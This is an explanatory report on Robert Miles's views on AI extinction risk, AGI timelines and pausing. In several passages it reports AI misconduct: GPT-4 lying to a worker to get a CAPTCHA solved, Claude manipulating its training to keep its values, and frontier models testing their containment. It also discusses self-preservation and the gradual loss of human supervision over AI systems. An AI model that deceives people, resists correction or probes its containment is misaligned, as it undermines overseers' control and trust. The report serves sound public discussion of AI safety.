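# Robert Miles on AI extinction risk, AGI timelines and pausing

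## Who Robert Miles is and where his views are recorded

Robert Miles is a British video maker who explains AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. He runs the YouTube channel Robert Miles AI Safety and narrates films for another channel, Rational Animations. Before starting his own channel, he appeared on Computerphile, a channel about computing. He believes that AI could cause human extinction, that systems as capable as people will probably arrive by the early 2030s, and that the companies building them are going ahead even though their own leaders think the danger is large.

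Miles described his career in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, an August 2025 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. As a computer science undergraduate at the University of Nottingham, he came to think that human-level AI was possible, would probably come in his lifetime and "would not go well by default". He decided to work on the problem, which seemed to require becoming a researcher, so he started a PhD. He admits that he was also putting off deciding what to do with his life. His PhD topic was AI, though not neural networks, the technology behind today's systems.

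He never finished. While still a student he had begun making videos with Computerphile, where he talked about AI safety because it interested him and most academic computer scientists were ignoring it. The videos did well. By his account, his own channel had a thousand subscribers before it had a thousand views, because Computerphile's audience subscribed before watching anything. The channel had 145,000 subscribers by November 2023, according to the notes for the AGI Show's *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*. According to the same notes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first persuaded him to take the subject seriously. Miles names Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as early influences.

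Miles's income in 2021 came from fans on the subscription site Patreon and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He told the interviewer Spencer Greenberg, in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), that YouTube was not a source of income for him, so he could ignore view counts. He therefore had little financial reason to exaggerate for clicks. But he is a participant in the debate. The people funding him already thought the subject important, and he was helping MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute present their research.

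More recently he has moved away from technical topics. He told Shapira that he had become more political, "small p political", because what people do about AI now matters more than the technical questions, though those still interest him most. MIRI had made a similar shift. Miles thinks the technical problem is more tractable than MIRI does, but he distinguishes between a problem that somebody could solve and one that our civilization is on course to solve. Much of his planned work answers bad arguments he keeps hearing, as his earlier video "10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety" did.

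### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Miles explained the "general" part to Greenberg using AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that plays the board game Go far better than any human. AlphaGo acts only on the board, so people who play against it lose only a game. A system with that kind of superiority in the world at large could foresee attempts to switch it off or correct its goals and plan around them, much as AlphaGo does with an opponent's moves. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything.

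Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A weak system with the wrong goals is mostly a nuisance. Greenberg compared this to driving, where bad steering does little damage at five miles an hour but the steering has to be superb at 150. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Miles treats this as a fact about goals and plans in general, so he thinks it doesn't depend on how a particular system is built. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research faster.

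A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, though definitions vary. Miles dislikes the word "doom" because he takes "doomed" to describe people in a peril they cannot escape, and he thinks this peril is "very escapable".

Three more terms come from the politics of AI. Frontier development is work to build general-purpose models more capable than any that exist. A pause is a halt to that work, by agreement or law, until stated conditions are met. A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI incident that persuades people to act.

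### Videos and interviews

Miles also posts on X as @robertskmiles. The longer items that bear on his views are these:

| Date | Item | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Interview with Spencer Greenberg on Clearer Thinking | Unscripted |
| Mid-2022 | Podcast that Shapira attributes to "Michael Tracy" | Unscripted |
| March 2023 | Computerphile video on the AI race | Edited video |
| May 2023 | Machine Learning Street Talk, with Tim Scarfe and Keith Duggar | Unscripted |
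| November 2023 | AGI Show, with Soroush Pour | Unscripted |
| 2024 | "AI Ruined My Year", on his own channel | Scripted video |
| 2025 | "AI Safety Career Advice! (And So Can You!)", on his own channel | Scripted video |
| August 2025 | Doom Debates, with Liron Shapira | Unscripted |

The scripted videos are the best evidence of what he thinks after reflection. He told Greenberg that he wants each one to be the best video on its subject and often throws work away halfway through. He told Shapira that he can simplify a great deal but can't bring himself to say a false sentence in a video. Because he takes this much care, he publishes slowly and irregularly. "AI Ruined My Year" had to cover everything that had happened in the field since his previous video, about a year earlier. A view that he held for a few months and then dropped could easily never appear on his channel.

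In interviews, Miles discusses more topics and commits himself to more claims, including dates and probabilities. When Shapira asked whether he normally avoids interviews, Miles said yes, because he is "not nearly as coherent" when he can't write, edit and cut what he is going to say, and he worries about saying something stupid. Clumsy wording in an interview therefore deserves a generous reading, and a surprising claim needs support from another source.

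He gave Shapira a second reason for caution, which I think matters more and also applies to his posts. He said his views on the technical side are fairly stable and move a little as new research appears, but his views on politics and public debate swing wildly with his blood sugar, his sleep, the people he has been talking to and the time he has spent on X. His statements about how AI systems behave are therefore likely to stay the same from one month to the next, while those about whether humanity will cope depend more on how things looked to him that day.

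Miles's fullest statement is an interview from August 2025. It is sixteen months old as of December 2026, so it doesn't include his views on the models released since then or on the political response to them.

### Second-hand accounts

Many people learn Miles's views from somebody else's summary, and this affects what they attribute to him. Miles noted a similar habit when he told Greenberg that people who cite a book have often only read a blog post or watched a video about it. He gave that as a reason for working on YouTube.

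NeatNit, a user of the discussion site Lemmy, described Miles's video "AI Ruined My Year" in a post that replaced another user's, because the earlier one had an AI-generated summary that NeatNit thought needed correcting. According to NeatNit, Miles covers an experiment in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it and lied when the worker asked whether it was a robot. NeatNit writes that Miles also describes researchers' efforts to slow AI development until safety work catches up, and finds it frightening that what had been mostly a fun hobby now gives him influence over the outcome.

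The video also discusses the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to test whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. A commenter in the same thread says that the older GPT-3.5 passed the standard version but failed when the names and objects were changed, while GPT-4 passed both. According to the commenter, Miles concluded that GPT-4 has the stronger "theory of mind". The commenter calls this absurd, since GPT-4 may simply be better at recognising a well-known puzzle when its details change. That is a reasonable worry about the test, but neither NeatNit's summary nor the complaint shows how strongly Miles made the claim, so readers would need to check the video before attributing it to him.

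Sympathisers include their own opinions when they describe Miles. In *Curb your AI safety*, lethalintelligence writes that Miles voiced his fears about an AI arms race on Computerphile in early 2023, days after the release of GPT-4. This is useful for dating his remarks, but the writer's added comment that his worst fears seemed to have come true by 2025 is not evidence of Miles's own opinion.

Hosts' introductions need the same care. Shapira's summary of the Doom Debates episode says Miles left his PhD in 2011 to focus entirely on AI safety communication. Miles himself says the idea of doing this for a living came to him only very gradually, after he had been on Computerphile for a while, and he never mentions 2011. The summary also puts in quotation marks the idea that humans may be the "least intelligent species capable of technological civilization". Miles said "least intelligent species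 that could develop a technological civilization", which has the same meaning but different wording.

Sources differ on how many views Miles's videos have. Greenberg said in 2021 that his technical videos had close to a million views, while the AGI Show notes, two years later, put his top video at about 600,000. Greenberg may have been counting Computerphile videos.

The show notes for *There is a good chance this kills everyone* (2023), a Machine Learning Street Talk episode, have no transcript, so they establish little beyond its topics and date. They list a discussion of timelines about 24 minutes in and one of regulation at an hour and 19 minutes. The title is in quotation marks, but no timestamp shows where Miles said it or in what context. The notes also call him a researcher, which describes his plan at Nottingham better than what he has done since.

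Some text that looks like his is by other people. In 2021 he was running a bot called Stampy, which collected questions from the comments under his videos and passed them to a Discord group of about a hundred supporters. The members wrote answers and voted on them, and Stampy posted the winning answers to YouTube. Miles's vote anchored the scoring, so he influenced which answers were posted, but he didn't write them. His narrating a film also doesn't mean he agrees with its thesis. Rational Animations has made videos about the economist Robin Hanson's theory of "grabby aliens", and when the theory came up in conversation with Shapira, Miles said that he found it interesting but didn't feel qualified to judge cosmology.

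### Errors in the transcripts

The Doom Debates transcript contains minor mishearings ("computer file" for Computerphile) and a few more serious errors. About an hour and five minutes in, it gives Miles two turns in a row, a remark about what to call the study of agents and then a longer one about whether one AI system or many would end up in charge. Presumably one of the speaker labels is wrong or a line from Shapira is missing, so it is worth checking the audio before quoting Miles from that stretch.

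A little earlier, on whether an AI system could pass its values on to the systems it builds, Miles appears to say that "it could fail to fail to align them to itself". Taken literally, this means the opposite of his point. He plainly meant "fail to align", and the repeated "fail to" is either a stumble or a transcription error.

When Shapira suggested that Miles's p(doom) was above 50 percent, like his own, Miles began his answer with "Yeah" but then broke off to say he was super uncertain about all of it. I don't think he agreed to the figure, though a quick reader could report that he did.

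Shapira names the host of the 2022 podcast as "Michael Tracy". This is almost certainly Michaël Trazzi, who hosts The Inside View, a podcast about existential risk from AI, though that is an inference from the similar-sounding names and the matching subject. Shapira quotes an AGI forecast from the episode, and that forecast is the baseline for any claim that Miles's timelines have changed.

### Open letters

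Four public statements since 2023 have called for action on the risks that Miles talks about. His signature on any of them would be firmer evidence of his views than a remark in an interview, but none of the four has it.

The first, in March 2023, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories of the October 2025 statement want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in", according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Both demands are close to Miles's concerns, but only a signatory list can show whether he signed.

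The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Miles isn't among the several hundred signatories shown on the organisation's page, but that list is incomplete, so he may still have signed it. When Shapira recited the statement to him in 2025, Miles agreed with the framing and called it a "very well written thing".

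The most recent of the four is "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories ask the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, if that ever becomes necessary. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the day of publication. It has 1,134 signatories, 867 of them named, and Miles is not among those named. His absence doesn't indicate his opinion of the proposal, because the statement was for employees of AI companies and he is a video maker.

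## The arguments for extinction risk and the probability he gives

Miles's case for catastrophe starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gather power and protect itself. He also thinks such systems could become far more capable than people, and that nobody knows how to ensure they want what people want. Most of this is general reasoning about goals, evolution and competition, so experiments can test only parts of it. He told Shapira that he keeps looking for counterarguments that make sense and mostly finds "cope" or fuzzy verbal thinking. He also said he probably ought to engage more with the best critics, so his low opinion of the other side is weaker evidence than the arguments themselves.

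### Goals and the means to them

Money, computing power and influence help with nearly anything. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, and it stops working towards its goal if someone changes that goal. Miles told Shapira that he therefore wasn't surprised by experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to manipulate its own training to keep its values the same.

Those experiments are good evidence that a system can protect its goals even if no one designed it to. They are weaker evidence of a drive for power, because goal protection is only one of the convergent means, and a system with good goals would protect them too.

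The argument also requires that the system pursue goals over some length of time. A program that only answers questions may have no use for resources. Miles discussed this on the Futurati Podcast, and in *Interview w/ Rob Miles* the host lists two points from their conversation: goal-directed behaviour might emerge from large training runs, and it might not matter whether it does, because people may build goal-directed systems on purpose as soon as they can. Later developments have supported the second point. In September 2026 Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, described "breathtaking leaps in autonomy" over the previous year.

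None of this settles what the goal would be. Miles bases his guess on human evolution, which selected people for reproductive success but produced people who care about other things. He points out that sperm banks pay donors, whereas a man who wanted to maximise his descendants would pay tens of thousands of dollars to donate. By analogy, a system trained to score well on benchmarks and please human raters might end up with a strange mixture of goals that merely correlated with high scores.

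Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two AI researchers who think the risk is low, dispute this analogy. They argue that evolution could only select genomes and had to leave each brain to learn from its surroundings, whereas developers choose the training data, adjust the network directly and correct behaviour they dislike. If so, the gap between what evolution selected for and what people want is weak evidence about AI. Shapira finds Pope unconvincing but grants that his arguments are sophisticated and might be right.

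Miles seems to accept part of the point. The Futurati host's list includes reasons why stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, may not be much like evolution, with the caveat that this is "no reason to think we're out of the woods". The caveat is correct, since refuting an analogy doesn't show that training will instil the right goals. But Miles's account of where bad goals come from relies heavily on the analogy. Pope and Belrose can also point to every well-behaved model as a sign that training mostly gives developers what they train for. To answer that, Miles needs a reason to think good behaviour won't last.

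### Alignment that does not carry over

His reason is that a well-behaved AI could build a successor that doesn't share its values. Shapira imagined Claude writing a script for a user that builds a new AI system, which nobody has trained to have good values as Anthropic trained Claude. Miles said this is the same alignment problem, with the AI now in the developers' position. It would want its successor to share its values, for roughly the reason people want AI to share theirs, and it might fail. He also worried more generally that a method that works on a small, weak system may not work on one that is smarter than its makers. He likes Claude, but the way it flatters people makes him nervous.

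One reply is that an AI system that couldn't align a successor would have a strong reason not to build one, and by then it might be better at alignment than people are. This is reassuring if the system is careful and free to wait, but less so if rivals are building successors of their own. Human developers set a discouraging precedent, since many of them accept that they can't yet align a superintelligence and are trying to build one anyway. So Miles has shown that the good behaviour of current models doesn't settle the question, but not that the handover would probably go wrong. He told Shapira only that there is no guarantee it would go right.

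### The room above human intelligence

A misaligned system is an extinction risk only if it can outdo humanity. Miles thinks it is nearly obvious that much lies beyond human ability, though some people doubt it. A large number of people working together can do far more than a few can, so physical systems more capable than one human already exist. If everyone on a huge project had the mind of John von Neumann, a great twentieth-century mathematician, the project would achieve even more, without anyone thinking in a way that no human ever has.

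The argument he finds most compelling is that humans are probably close to the minimum intelligence that a technological civilization requires. Because culture changes much faster than genes, a less intelligent ancestor capable of developing science and industry would have done so long before evolution produced anything cleverer, and its members "would be the ones having this conversation". He allows for a delay of perhaps hundreds of thousands of years, which is short by evolutionary standards, and admits that his numbers are rough.

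The argument is neat but has two gaps. First, intelligence may not have been the last requirement to be met. If our ancestors were clever enough for a long time but lacked language, large settled groups or a stable climate, humans could be well above the minimum. Second, being near the minimum doesn't show how much higher intelligence can go. The argument does undermine the assumption that humans are near the top, which is all Miles needs if his other examples show that greater intelligence is possible.

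Shapira described the sceptic's position as the view that smarter minds are possible, but people have already achieved most of what intelligence can achieve. Miles replied that this argument would have seemed very convincing in the year 1200. It also seems to imply that geniuses can't solve useful problems that everyone else has failed to solve, but they plainly do.

Physics might still limit what an AI system could do. Miles discussed this with the hosts of Machine Learning Street Talk in 2023, along with the limits of human intelligence and criticisms of people who worry about extinction. The episode's notes don't give the hosts' positions, but the general objection is partly right. Nobody can forecast the weather months ahead through intelligence alone, and many experiments can't be sped up. But an AI system wouldn't need unlimited powers to take control from people, only a large enough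 advantage over them.

The notes also cite a paper by Rylan Schaeffer and his co-authors, who argue that some apparently sudden jumps in language models' abilities, known as "emergent" abilities, come from how researchers score the tests. If they are right, developers may get more warning of dangerous abilities, but models could still become just as capable.

### Competition and worthy successors

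Miles told Shapira that AI systems might wipe people out suddenly or gradually displace them, and that either a single system or an ecosystem of systems might end up in charge. He has a separate reason to worry about an ecosystem.

Miles draws on Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population grows until food runs short. In a stable population, only two children per couple survive on average, however many are born. Humans have escaped this for a while because technology has outpaced population, but software could quickly end that escape. A digital agent that found enough resources for a second copy of itself could make one instantly and accurately. If it could also edit its own mind, it could remove whatever slowed it down, possibly including art, love, music and friendship. Most agents might refuse to give these up, but those that agreed would gain a slightly larger share of resources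 each time, until they owned nearly everything. Miles therefore thinks that keeping AI from killing people right away is not enough to secure a future with much value in it.

The economist Robin Hanson and Miles agree on much of this prediction but disagree about whether the outcome would be bad. In 2009 Hanson named the present the "dream time", an unusual period in which people have far more than they need to survive, and Miles took up the phrase with enthusiasm. But when Shapira summarised Hanson's view as being that whatever replaces humans is almost certainly a "worthy successor", Miles said he didn't understand that perspective at all. A defender of Hanson could say that people a thousand years ago would find modern lives alien, and nobody calls their replacement by us a catastrophe. Miles would have to answer that we still enjoy music and one another's company, and that the winners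 of the competition he describes might enjoy nothing.

That answer is strong only if competition would remove everything of the kind, and one of Miles's own premises counts against this. By instrumental convergence, an agent that loves music has a reason not to delete its love of music. It could postpone the music and compete as ruthlessly as its rivals, with its values intact. But if the competition never ended, it would never get to the music. So the bleak result depends on rivalry that is both permanent and uncoordinated, and a single dominant system or a binding agreement would prevent it. Miles accepts this. He thinks an aligned superintelligence could change the underlying dynamics and support very large numbers of happy people, though he doubts this would happen unless somebody aimed for it. He also rejects the degrowth movement, which he calls anti-human.

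Hanson also disagrees with Miles about the odds. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports that Hanson puts the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world at less than 1 percent. This estimate covers less than p(doom) as Miles uses the term, because it leaves out slow displacement, which Hanson might not count as a loss anyway.

### A range instead of a number

When Shapira asked for his p(doom) in August 2025, Miles said he didn't know and gave no estimate of his own. He thought estimates below 10 percent or above 90 percent were overconfident and any figure in between was "plausibly defensible".

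He also thought the question was a poor one. He compared it to an argument among a skyscraper's engineers about whether the building would collapse and kill everyone inside. One puts the chance at 80 percent, another calls him a doomer and says it's only 2 or 3 percent, and somebody suggests building it to find out. Nobody would think the engineer with the lower figure had won. Miles considers any risk above a fraction of a percent either unacceptable or enough to make AI the most important problem facing humanity.

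Shapira replied that the important question is whether the figure has one digit or two, because 15 percent and 85 percent call for much the same response. Miles thought Shapira was still conceding too much. He said that with a bridge or an aircraft, the only debate worth having is how many nines follow "99 point" in the probability that it won't kill everybody. At 99.99 percent, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. Shapira thought most people could leave the problem to a few specialists at about that level, but Miles didn't name a threshold.

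Miles wants a technical argument that the system is safe. Its makers should be able to show that it won't fail catastrophically if their assumptions hold, and they should have checked those assumptions and the logic carefully. Some risk would remain because they could have made a mistake, but all of it would come from outside their model. For AI, he sees decent arguments that things will go badly and weak, informal arguments that they will go well.

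The comparison is little help in estimating how likely catastrophe is. Civil engineers can promise such high reliability because they have centuries of collapsed buildings to learn from, and no such record exists for superintelligence. Cancelling advanced AI might also do far more harm than cancelling a skyscraper, because a great many people could die whom better medicine would have saved. The comparison does hold for the burden of proof. Even Hanson's figure would be too high for a bridge, and people who propose to risk everyone else's lives normally have to show that the project is safe, with uncertainty counting against them.

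By September 2026 this way of talking had reached a much larger audience. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that he put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios compared this to Boeing's head of safety saying much the same about the next generation of aircraft. It also reported estimates of 10 to 20 percent from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These figures measure different outcomes over different periods, so they can't be used to rank Miles against the others, but they do show that the bottom half of his range is ordinary among people who build the technology.

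### Why the figure swings

Miles says a civilization can fail at a solvable problem, because there is no rule that we only face problems we are equipped to handle. He compares this to a school group project in which you realise that your team isn't up to the work, though a better team would manage. He finds it plausible that the technical problem is hard but doable, at least short of true superintelligence. He says getting people to do it is "a lot harder", and describes it as trying to configure a pile of monkeys.

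His p(doom) therefore combines a technical estimate that he considers fairly stable with a political one that changes with his mood. He is fairly confident that things will be fine if humanity makes all the right choices, and about equally confident of disaster if it ignores the problem completely, but he doesn't know which it will do.

An example with this report's own numbers, not Miles's, shows how much this matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if humanity responds seriously, 50 percent if it carries on as usual and 95 percent if it is negligent. Two forecasters accept all three figures but disagree about how people will behave.

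| Response | Risk given that response | Hopeful forecaster's weight | Gloomy forecaster's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 5% | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Business as usual | 50% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Negligent | 95% | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| **Overall risk** | | **about 21%** | **about 75%** |

The bottom row is the sum of each risk multiplied by its weight. The forecasters' totals differ by 54 points even though they agree about AI, and one person's total could change by as much between a good week and a bad one. A technical discovery would change the totals much less. If research cut the business-as-usual risk from 50 to 40 percent, the hopeful total would fall by 2.5 points and the gloomy one by 3.5.

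A forecast can also become wrong, through no mistake by the forecaster, because people react to it. Miles pointed out that if everybody believed p(doom) was 99 percent, it wouldn't be 99 percent, because they would act. If everybody thinks the risk is low and does nothing, it rises. Suppose the gloomy forecaster publishes the 75 percent, and it scares people enough to move 0.2 of the weight from negligent to serious. The risk drops to about 57 percent. If people instead relax because of the hopeful 21 percent, and the same weight moves the other way, the risk climbs to about 39 percent.

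Miles sees this pattern in the millennium bug, the fault that threatened to make computers misread dates in the year 2000. He said people remember it as a fuss over nothing, when the fuss led to the work that prevented the failures. He sees the same pattern in nuclear war, where he thinks people were right to call the risk unacceptably high, even though those who were sure war would come were wrong. In his view, the world got through "only just". The history of near misses supports his view that the risk was unacceptably high, though surviving once doesn't show how large it was.

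His explanation for the swings depends on his technical views being roughly right. If Pope and Belrose are right that training usually works, the risks in the middle column might be more like 1, 3 and 10 percent. The hopeful forecaster would then arrive at about 2 percent, still far too high for a skyscraper, and the gloomy one at about 7. Human behaviour would no longer dominate the answer. Miles told Shapira that he has "a ton of model uncertainty" and also that most of his uncertainty is about people. These statements are compatible, but his critics mainly dispute the technical part, where his views are most settled.

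### The 90–99 percent figure

A forum post about a podcast search tool gives a very different p(doom) for Miles, 90–99 percent, and quotes him as saying, "My mainline prediction is doom. It doesn't look good." The post gives no date or episode for the quotation.

The most likely source is his interview with Trazzi, published in August 2022. *What's actually inside 1,259 hours of AI safety podcasts*, by the maker of the same tool, says that the tool covers The Inside View and Miles's own channel, among others. Trazzi (2024), in *The Inside View*, describes the interview as partly about why Miles is "not that optimistic about humanity's survival", and more than half an hour of it is under the heading "Avoiding Doom". Shapira also recalled Miles saying on other podcasts that in his mainline scenario, things become uncontrollable.

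None of this confirms the wording or the number, so both remain second-hand until someone matches the words to a recording. The tool's maker says that speaker names sometimes come from episode titles, so a search result could credit a guest with something the host said. Trazzi's feed also includes an episode in which Miles discusses the researcher Paul Christiano's views on "doom".

If both are genuine and date from 2022, Miles has become less pessimistic, since he now calls anything above 90 percent overconfident. The firmer evidence suggests that his view has changed less. He was gloomy about survival in 2022, and in 2025 he still thought the danger was enormous. He told Shapira that he didn't feel he had learned that much about AI since 2022. His feelings about the danger have changed more clearly. When Shapira admitted that part of him was enjoying the ride, Miles said he had been much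 closer to that attitude a few years earlier.

The quotation is closer to his present view than it looks. A mainline prediction is the outcome that someone finds most likely if the current course continues. Miles rejects the word "doomed" because it implies that the course can't change. When Shapira suggested that Miles had already accepted at a gut level that the ship was probably sinking, Miles replied that the ship hadn't hit anything, but that it was heading straight for a big iceberg and there wasn't long to steer.

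## When he expects AGI and what he expects to follow

In the August 2025 interview, Shapira reminded Miles that he had put AGI about ten years away on the 2022 podcast, and Miles didn't dispute it. Counting from mid-2022, that would be about mid-2032. Shapira asked whether, with three years gone, the estimate was now seven years. Miles said seven was plausible but towards the high end of his range, and that a shorter wait seemed more likely than a longer one.

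Seven years from August 2025 is August 2032, which is close to his rough estimate in 2022, but by 2025 he thought AGI would more likely than not arrive sooner. He said he had "come down, but not enormously". That would fit a middle date of 2030 or 2031, though he didn't name one. He also said that the answer depends on how you define AGI. Shapira suggested the figure of seven years, so Miles might have given a different number unprompted.

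Between those two interviews, in May 2023, he spent about seven minutes discussing "AI Progress and Timelines" with the hosts of Machine Learning Street Talk, but the show's notes don't include a figure. His latest known answer is from August 2025, and he may well have changed his mind in 2026, because many forecasters did.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The biggest change came from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. One of its milestones is the superhuman AI researcher, which a company has reached when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a company to reach this milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially.

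In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

Their main new evidence in November was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of their scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. Raising 2 to the power of 0.8 gives roughly 1.7, and doing the same to the ends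 of METR's range gives an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4. Their forecast moved a long way because of this uncertain estimate, so it could move back.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is nearly as bullish. He provisionally estimates a 65 percent chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is much less bullish. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July that AI systems improving themselves probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

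| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | Mid-2022 | AGI | About 2032 |
| Miles | August 2025 | AGI | More likely before August 2032 than after |
| Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | Median of 2038 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |

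The milestones differ, so the dates aren't directly comparable. But AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is a higher bar than AGI, so if Lifland and colleagues are right, AGI will arrive several years before 2032. That wouldn't refute what Miles said in August 2025, since he thought an earlier date more likely, but it would make "not enormously" look far too cautious.

It would also be a common mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen would have done pretty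 well.

### What he extrapolates from

Most of what happened in AI after 2022 was what Miles had expected, so he didn't think of 2022 as a long time ago. OpenAI's GPT-2 had shown that a language model improved a great deal when it was made bigger, and GPT-3 had shown that further increases in size kept working. "The line is still straight", he said, referring to a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes.

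On such a chart, each step along an axis multiplies a quantity instead of adding to it. A straight line means that every tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's prediction errors by the same proportion. If the first tenfold increase removes 10 percent of the error, the next removes 10 percent of what is left and takes ten times as much computing power. Steady progress through scaling therefore requires spending to grow exponentially. Miles expected scaling to keep working for a while, and *Interview w/ Rob Miles* lists reasons to think it can still bring much more improvement. He told Shapira that he had seen slightly less improvement in algorithms than he expected.

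His 2022 expectations have proved more accurate than some others. Shapira recalled that Robin Hanson doubted at the time that AI would bring in more than a billion dollars a year, a prediction Hanson later admitted was wrong.

But a trend in prediction error can't by itself give a date for AGI. Somebody has to decide how low the error must be before a model can do a scientist's job, because the chart doesn't show this. Miles's ten-year estimate therefore relied on his own judgement as well as the trend. He recognises this weakness in other people's forecasts. When he and Shapira discussed economic growth, he said that a trend that lasts long enough "starts to feel like a law of the universe", but that trends continue only until they change.

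Miles gave algorithms a small role, and that part of his account has aged worst. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had typically guessed too high. Miles was one of those outsiders and had no access to the companies' figures. The disagreement may also be partly about words. Todd names four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, giving a model more computing time for each answer, and the software that lets it work as an agent. Somebody could reasonably call a large increase in the second or third "scaling", although companies had to invent methods to make it effective.

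Kaplan's account weakens the basis for Miles's dates but makes Miles's story about what comes next more plausible. If better methods drive most progress, automated researchers would speed up the main source of progress, rather than spend much of their time waiting for chips as they would if it came mainly from bigger computers. They would still need computing power to run experiments, though, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

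### The course he expects

Miles's scenario begins with an AI system that can do an AI researcher's entire job. A company could then run large communities of these systems. Shapira asked whether this would be a "FOOM", the field's word for self-improvement so fast that nobody can manage it. Miles wasn't sure it would count as one. He expected a very rapid acceleration, but didn't know how rapid and hadn't looked into how good people's models of it were.

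The speed depends on how often the work has to stop for a human, which Miles sees as a matter of degree. A programmer may check an AI system's code every two minutes because the system can't be trusted to work alone for longer. Once a system can go a month between checks, it can complete an entire research project unsupervised.

Companies would be tempted to check agents' work less because human checking limits how much time faster agents can save. In a made-up example, agents' work takes up 90 percent of the time on a project and human checking takes the other 10. If the agents became a hundred times faster, the project would finish about nine times as fast. Even with unlimited agent speed, the gain couldn't exceed ten times, because people would still take as long to check the work. If checking had taken only 1 percent of the time, the same hundredfold increase in agent speed would make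 the project finish about fifty times as fast.

Miles expects human supervision to weaken. People may formally stay in charge, or believe they are supervising, while too much is happening for them to understand. He expects automated researchers to eventually discover something conceptually new that works better than language models and needs less computing power. By then companies will have built enormous numbers of chips for the old methods, so the new systems will be able to run fast and in large numbers immediately.

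This is also where he expects safety to break down. Most of what people have learned about getting language models to behave as intended, which only ever provided weak assurances, would stop being relevant. After several generations, very few people would understand how the systems work. The systems would care about by-products of their training and be capable enough to get what they wanted. Miles doesn't claim to know what happens after that.

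He warned Shapira against taking the story too seriously. He found it hard to tell whether he really thought it more likely than the alternatives or it only "hangs together better as a story". The caution is well placed, because if each of five steps has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 33 percent. But his worry about extinction doesn't depend on getting every step right, since language models could cause a catastrophe even if nothing replaces them.

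As of December 2026, the first step has the best support. If METR is even roughly right, AI is already speeding up research at one leading company while humans are still involved, which is how Miles thought it would start.

The evidence on supervision is mixed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company's strongest models continually test the containment around its training runs, so AI now does some of the guarding. But OpenAI has also built a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Anthropic has postponed training its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). In Miles's default path, people prioritize speed but don't go literally as fast as they can. A two-week wait is compatible with that, but companies have been more willing to slow down than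 his account suggests.

The later steps remain untested. The leading systems are still based on language models, so nobody knows whether today's safety techniques would still work on systems built with a different method.

### Warning shots

A bad enough scare might interrupt this sequence. Shapira hoped that AI would start to behave like a computer virus, because people would then learn they were fighting something that kept getting better at fighting. Miles doubted that a useful warning shot would come.

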